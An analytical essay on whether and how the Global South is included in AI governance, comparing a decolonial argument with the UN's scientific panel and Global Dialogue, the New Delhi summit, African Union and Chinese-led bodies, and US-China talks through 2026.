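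People who want the Global South included in AI governance can have very different reasons, as the debate over data labelling shows. Png objects to low pay because it exploits workers. Abungu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that Southern countries raise labellers' minimum wage and require psychological support for them, mainly because this would make highly capable AI more expensive to build. They note that it would also address human rights concerns, and concede that rich companies might just pay the extra cost. If the higher cost drove the work elsewhere, someone trying to slow AI down would count that as a partial success, but the labellers would lose their income. The plan could also make AI less safe, since human feedback is one of the main methods companies use to make models behave well, and a careless company might buy less of it if the price rose.

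They also suggest taxing the labelling industry, and using conditions on aid and loans to persuade reluctant governments to impose the tax. Png could hardly accept this, because lenders would be choosing a policy for poor countries in order to reduce a risk that the lenders had ranked first.

Png thinks the Global South is owed participation because the people who bear the harms should share in decisions about them. Adan also gives an ethical reason, but most of her reasons concern what rich countries stand to gain. Similarly, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) mentions equity and the varied effects of technology on different communities, but suggests that effectiveness is perhaps the strongest argument for wider involvement, since bad actors can move to wherever the rules are weakest.

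An argument from usefulness gives the most influence to countries that could wreck an agreement. India would get a serious hearing, while a small country with no large data centres and few AI developers might be invited but have little say, however badly AI affected its people. But unlike Png's argument, the argument from usefulness gives powerful states a reason to bargain, since an agreement could fail without Southern support.

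The catastrophic-risk researchers mostly want Southern countries to join or put pressure on existing institutions, whereas Png wants to redistribute power within them. Abungu and colleagues propose training conferences to teach Southern officials about the risks of highly capable AI, partly so that they don't too readily accept the claim that AI will bring development. This is sensible up to a point, because officials can't negotiate well about risks they don't understand. But the conferences would become the kind of inclusion Png criticises if the organisers had already decided which risks mattered and the officials couldn't change the list.

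### Objections to the decolonial argument

Some of this work gives reasons to doubt decolonial accounts of AI, though its authors didn't offer it as criticism of Png. One problem is that such accounts can become very hard to refute. Effoduh and Mudeyi acknowledge that AI development thrives in cities such as Lagos, Nairobi and Bangalore, which looks like evidence against a Northern monopoly. They answer that they mean a concentration of influence, not an absence of other actors, and that these hubs still work within global standards that may not suit local needs. The reply is reasonable, but unless they name a standard and show how it harms a company in Lagos, both success and failure in the South would confirm the theory.

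Southern governments pose another difficulty, as in the Huduma Namba case. Abungu and colleagues, writing for CIGI, cite reports that Uganda and Zimbabwe have used AI surveillance against journalists, politicians and activists, and warn that weak courts and underfunded civil society may be unable to prevent worse abuses. Effoduh and Mudeyi recognise that surveillance serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers. They call for regulation centred on human rights, but don't say who would enforce those rights against a government that had just gained control of the data.

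Public opinion poses a problem for both camps. The CIGI paper cites surveys in which people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI than people in rich ones, and a study that found higher trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. It treats this trust as a weakness that manipulators could exploit, and links the danger to lower levels of education. Png's second role would have people in the South interpret AI's harms from their own experience, but many of them might report mainly benefits. A decolonial critic could reply that most users don't see the mining and labelling behind AI, so their optimism reflects only part of the picture. That may well be right, but the critic would then be another expert correcting what people in the South say about their own lives.

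## How do the global AI bodies built since 2022 compare with what the paper asks?

Png's three kinds of power make a workable test of the AI bodies that governments have set up since she wrote. We can ask who can afford to take part (power over resources), who chooses the topics (power over agendas) and who decides (power over decisions).

Two years after Png's paper, most countries still lacked even a formal seat. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven AI agreements made outside the UN, from the OECD's 2019 principles to the 2024 Seoul summit's ministerial declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none.

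| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The figure of seven countries is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the agreements was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have been party to all of them. The figure of 118 is stronger evidence, although the advisory body left out regional agreements and the UN's own, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The body also counted a country as a party if it had endorsed the text, so the count doesn't show which countries helped write the agreements.

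### The UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the Assembly appoints them. They write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". One co-chair must come from a developing country and one from a developed country. The first co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist.

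The appointment vote in February 2026 gave Southern governments a kind of power they lack in the G7. The United States called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and demanded a recorded vote. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote.

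Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, an opinion essay by a scientist who used to work at the UN's nuclear agency, observes that small island states and smaller African countries were absent more often than others, and takes this as a sign of quiet dissatisfaction. The absences could also have a more ordinary explanation, since small missions can't cover every meeting and a member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote. At the same session, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had just paid enough to get back under that limit.

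By nationality, the panel's 40 experts come from 37 countries, eight of them from Africa. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted them by where they are based and found more than half in Europe and North America, with nine in the United States and only three in Africa. The Envoy essay places more than two-thirds of the panel in the North by origin or dual nationality, but it doesn't list their names, so the figure is hard to check.

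Kherroubi Garcia adds that people don't shed their background when they emigrate, which is fair. A Nigerian researcher in London may understand Lagos very well. But her work strengthens a British university, and the Nigerian government can't call on that university's laboratories or staff when it needs advice. The Envoy essay rightly says that the panel achieves inclusion through individuals who move abroad, which leaves the institutions in their home countries no stronger.

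It is less clear who sets the panel's agenda. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel's July 2026 preliminary report gives much more room to frontier AI (the most capable systems) and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use. They say the panel doesn't explain how it ranked its topics, and that the ranking resembles the research interests of some of its best-known members. They also point out that the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund pay for the panel, in undisclosed amounts. They say this isn't evidence of capture. The ranking doesn't prove Northern bias either, since some researchers in Nairobi would also rank catastrophic risk high.

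Southern governments lost an earlier argument about control of the UN's AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that the developing countries' bloc wanted governments to have a loose role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts. Northern states fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. This counts against the panel on Png's test, but the North had a reasonable case. Tucker and colleagues note that governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, which they consider the most serious problem for that panel's independence. An AI panel that answered to Southern ministries might say less about how those ministries use AI.

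The panel's mandate also limits what it can do for its Southern critics. The Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) accuses it of collecting damning evidence of concentrated wealth and then proposing remedies that leave "the architecture of power and greed intact". But the Assembly has told the panel to be non-prescriptive, so it was never likely to propose a new distribution of power. Danish's *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (2026), written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, makes requests closer to the panel's mandate. It asks the panel to work out how much value AI companies extract from Southern data, who bears the costs of the AI build-out, and which international forums neglect Southern priorities. Even this may be difficult,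 because the panel may only synthesise existing research. It can say little about what Kenyan or Bolivian data are worth, for example, if nobody has funded a good study of the question.

### The Global Dialogue

The UN says on its website that "every country has a seat at the table" at the Dialogue. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This was a large change from the advisory body's count two years earlier.

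The agenda is the most evenly shared part of the Dialogue. Each year the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and they choose the main topics within seven areas the Assembly has set. El Salvador and Estonia held the posts in 2026, and Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will hold them in 2027. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the first pair as an attempt to shift influence away from the usual Western states.

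But the Dialogue has very little to decide. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that it can't produce binding rules, and that the co-chairs write the summary themselves. Governments don't negotiate the text, which reduces its political weight. The 18-page summary for 2026 was published on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of agreement: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation.

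Southern civil society groups had asked for much more. In the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions made five demands:

- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the taking of Southern labour, minerals, land, energy and water;
- common but differentiated responsibilities, a principle from climate negotiations under which richer countries carry heavier duties;
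- action against corporate impunity in the supply chains of data and AI;
- a fair international framework for governing data;
- investment in publicly owned computing power for the world.

The summary comes closest to the last of these, since it supports investment in computing capacity. Its four areas of agreement don't include heavier duties for rich countries or liability for companies. Those are the demands that would burden powerful participants, so their absence fits Png's argument. It also fits the simpler explanation that 163 delegations will seldom agree on burdensome commitments in two days.

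Southern governments didn't press all of these demands. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars compare the statements delegations made in Geneva. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay speaks for the bloc at the UN this year, but when it spoke for itself, it called for AI grounded in human rights law. The scholars think states are closest to agreement on universal access to AI technology. A Southern majority could therefore set the agenda and still leave out people like the Nubian petitioners in Kenya, who needed protection from their own state.

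Funding is the weakest point of both bodies. The Assembly told the UN secretariat to support them from existing resources, and only encouraged states, companies and foundations to pay for delegates' travel. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, describes governments that cannot afford to send anyone to negotiations, and ministries that lack the expertise to form a position on technical questions. The UN has proposed a global AI fund of $3 billion, roughly half of one per cent of the $582 billion or so that companies invested in AI in 2025.

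The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs must hold talks between governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation later that year, at which the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

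### The New Delhi summit

Outside the UN, a series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and moved through Seoul and Paris to New Delhi in February 2026. More than 90 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States and China. In the UN count, 75 countries had been party to any of the seven earlier agreements, so at least 15 or so of the New Delhi signatories must have been party to none.

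*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) credits India with changing the focus of the summits. Earlier summits dealt mainly with frontier risks, safety research and public-interest AI. The New Delhi declaration is about national sovereignty, wider access to AI resources, and innovation that suits local needs. India also set up working groups, put civil society sessions on the official programme and opened the summit to the public.

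Hickok and colleagues doubt that all this attendance brought influence. On the day the prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives, the organisers kept civil society out. Discussions among academics and campaigners had little connection to the government track that settled the outcome. They call this a "participation paradox", in which civil society groups speak on more and more panels but remain largely excluded from setting the agenda and making decisions. The signatories' commitments are voluntary, and nobody is responsible for monitoring them.

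Hickok and colleagues know the summit first-hand, since their organisations ran a side event there for more than 400 people, but they also want a larger role for groups like their own. They give no example of a proposal that civil society made and governments dropped. Comparing the working groups' published outcomes with the final declaration could test their claim.

Both sides of this dispute may be right, because they are talking about different people. Hosting gave the Indian government power over the agenda, while Indian campaigners got a platform. The benefit to a small country of signing is less clear. India's power ended with the summit. The series has no secretariat or rules for choosing hosts, and Switzerland has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the next meeting, in Geneva in June 2027.

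### African and Chinese-led alternatives

Southern governments have the most control over the agenda when they build something themselves. In July 2024 the 55-member African Union released a continental AI strategy. Okolo and Raji (2026) explain in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the strategy sorts AI's risks by type, whereas the European Union's AI Act ranks systems by how dangerous they are. Its four categories are environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies; system-level risks, such as bias and data protection breaches; structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access; and risks to African values, including the loss of indigenous knowledge.

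Several of these are harms that Png says Northern bodies neglect, and the continental strategy is a good example of her third role, offering other ways to govern. But it isn't binding, so a foreign company that builds a data centre in a dry region would have to follow the host country's law, not what the strategy says about water. By July 2025 about 13 African countries had strategies or draft policies of their own, but these were mostly soft law.

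In July 2026 China led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 members. Schoemaker notes that it exists for cooperation and doesn't make rules. He groups it with the OECD's principles, the G7's code and Pax Silica, an American-led effort on the AI supply chain, because each group decides its own membership. He writes that for countries with nothing to trade, such bodies are "not governance mechanisms but queues", and that the computing power and standards these countries eventually receive come on somebody else's terms. Schoemaker works for the UN's university and has an interest in the UN's success, but his argument applies to the Chinese-led organisation as much as to Pax Silica. A poor country that switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one may get a better price but still have no say over the technology.

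At their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of BRICS, the group that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued a statement calling for the UN to be at the centre of global AI governance. That would give every state a formal voice, and China would give up very little as long as the UN's forum can't bind anyone.

None of these arrangements guarantees that citizens have a say at home. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), found working mechanisms for civil society groups to take part in AI governance in only 36 of 135 countries. In the rest, nearly three-quarters of the total, a delegate to Geneva could not have drawn on a regular domestic process for hearing such groups. The data end in September 2025, and having a working mechanism doesn't mean that officials listened to anyone.

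The index also suggests that writing more policy hasn't given Southern governments much more control. The average number of responsible-AI topics in their national frameworks rose from 2.5 in the 2024 edition to 4.7 in the 2026 edition. But 78% of the frameworks they apply to these topics are non-binding, compared with 42% in the North. In a foreword, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar attributes this to a lack of bargaining power, because these governments must regulate technologies they depend on and can't replace. His own examples complicate this explanation, since Peru has passed a comprehensive binding AI law and Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them.

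### Can the powerful act without everyone else?

All of this may matter little if the real decisions are made elsewhere. *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that a small number of private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. The states that host these companies can overrule them. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make the AI company Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide. Users regained access 18 days later because of another decision in Washington.

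The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI directly. In September 2026 the American government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US treasury secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. Other countries could not have raised military uses in the UN's new forum, because the General Assembly restricted the UN panel and Dialogue to non-military AI.

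This is a serious objection to Png as well as to the UN, because she wants governance bodies to share power that they don't have. Even if every committee in Geneva adopted her reforms, the companies would still set their own release dates. But the objection has limits. The Shenzhen talks produced no published rules, and an agreement between two governments wouldn't bind developers in India or the Gulf. The companies also need minerals, electricity, data and customers from countries that weren't at the talks.

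Southern governments used this dependence in their arguments at the UN in September 2026. The Democratic Republic of Congo's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister connected Africa's minerals to its claim to "a stake in shaping the rules". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects these and other speeches. Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that fairness requires giving every state a chance to shape the rules for a technology that affects them all. Bangladesh's foreign minister said that 128 delegations had raised AI that year, up from five in 2022, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (Dunya News, 2026).

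Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If a few governments and companies decide when AI is too dangerous to release, they also decide who gets to use it in the meantime. A pause could keep everyone safer but also preserve the current ranking of countries. Dar's position leaves room for a deal in which poorer states support limits on the most dangerous systems in return for access to the rest and a say in which systems are limited.

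Southern leaders shared no position beyond wanting a larger role. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia". Turkey's president wanted a UN convention on AI. Argentina's president opposed any regulation in advance, and India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. These divisions will make it hard for Southern countries to act together in withholding cobalt, votes or anything else as a bargaining tactic.

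On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it presides over the G20 in 2027. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, lists human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure could help countries that can't test frontier models themselves, if companies report to everyone and not only to G20 members. Beneficial use comes closest to what Bangladesh and Congo asked for, but it isn't yet a promise of computing power, technology transfer or money.

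The compact does poorly on the other two questions. Britain has chosen the topics, and the G20 will decide. Pakistan, Bangladesh and Barbados aren't G20 members, and Congo and Nigeria would have to rely on the African Union's seat for representation. Large Southern members could refuse to sign, as three of them did with the Osaka Track in 2019. Burnham could partly address Dar's warning by bringing a draft to the UN Dialogue in May, while governments outside the G20 can still change it.
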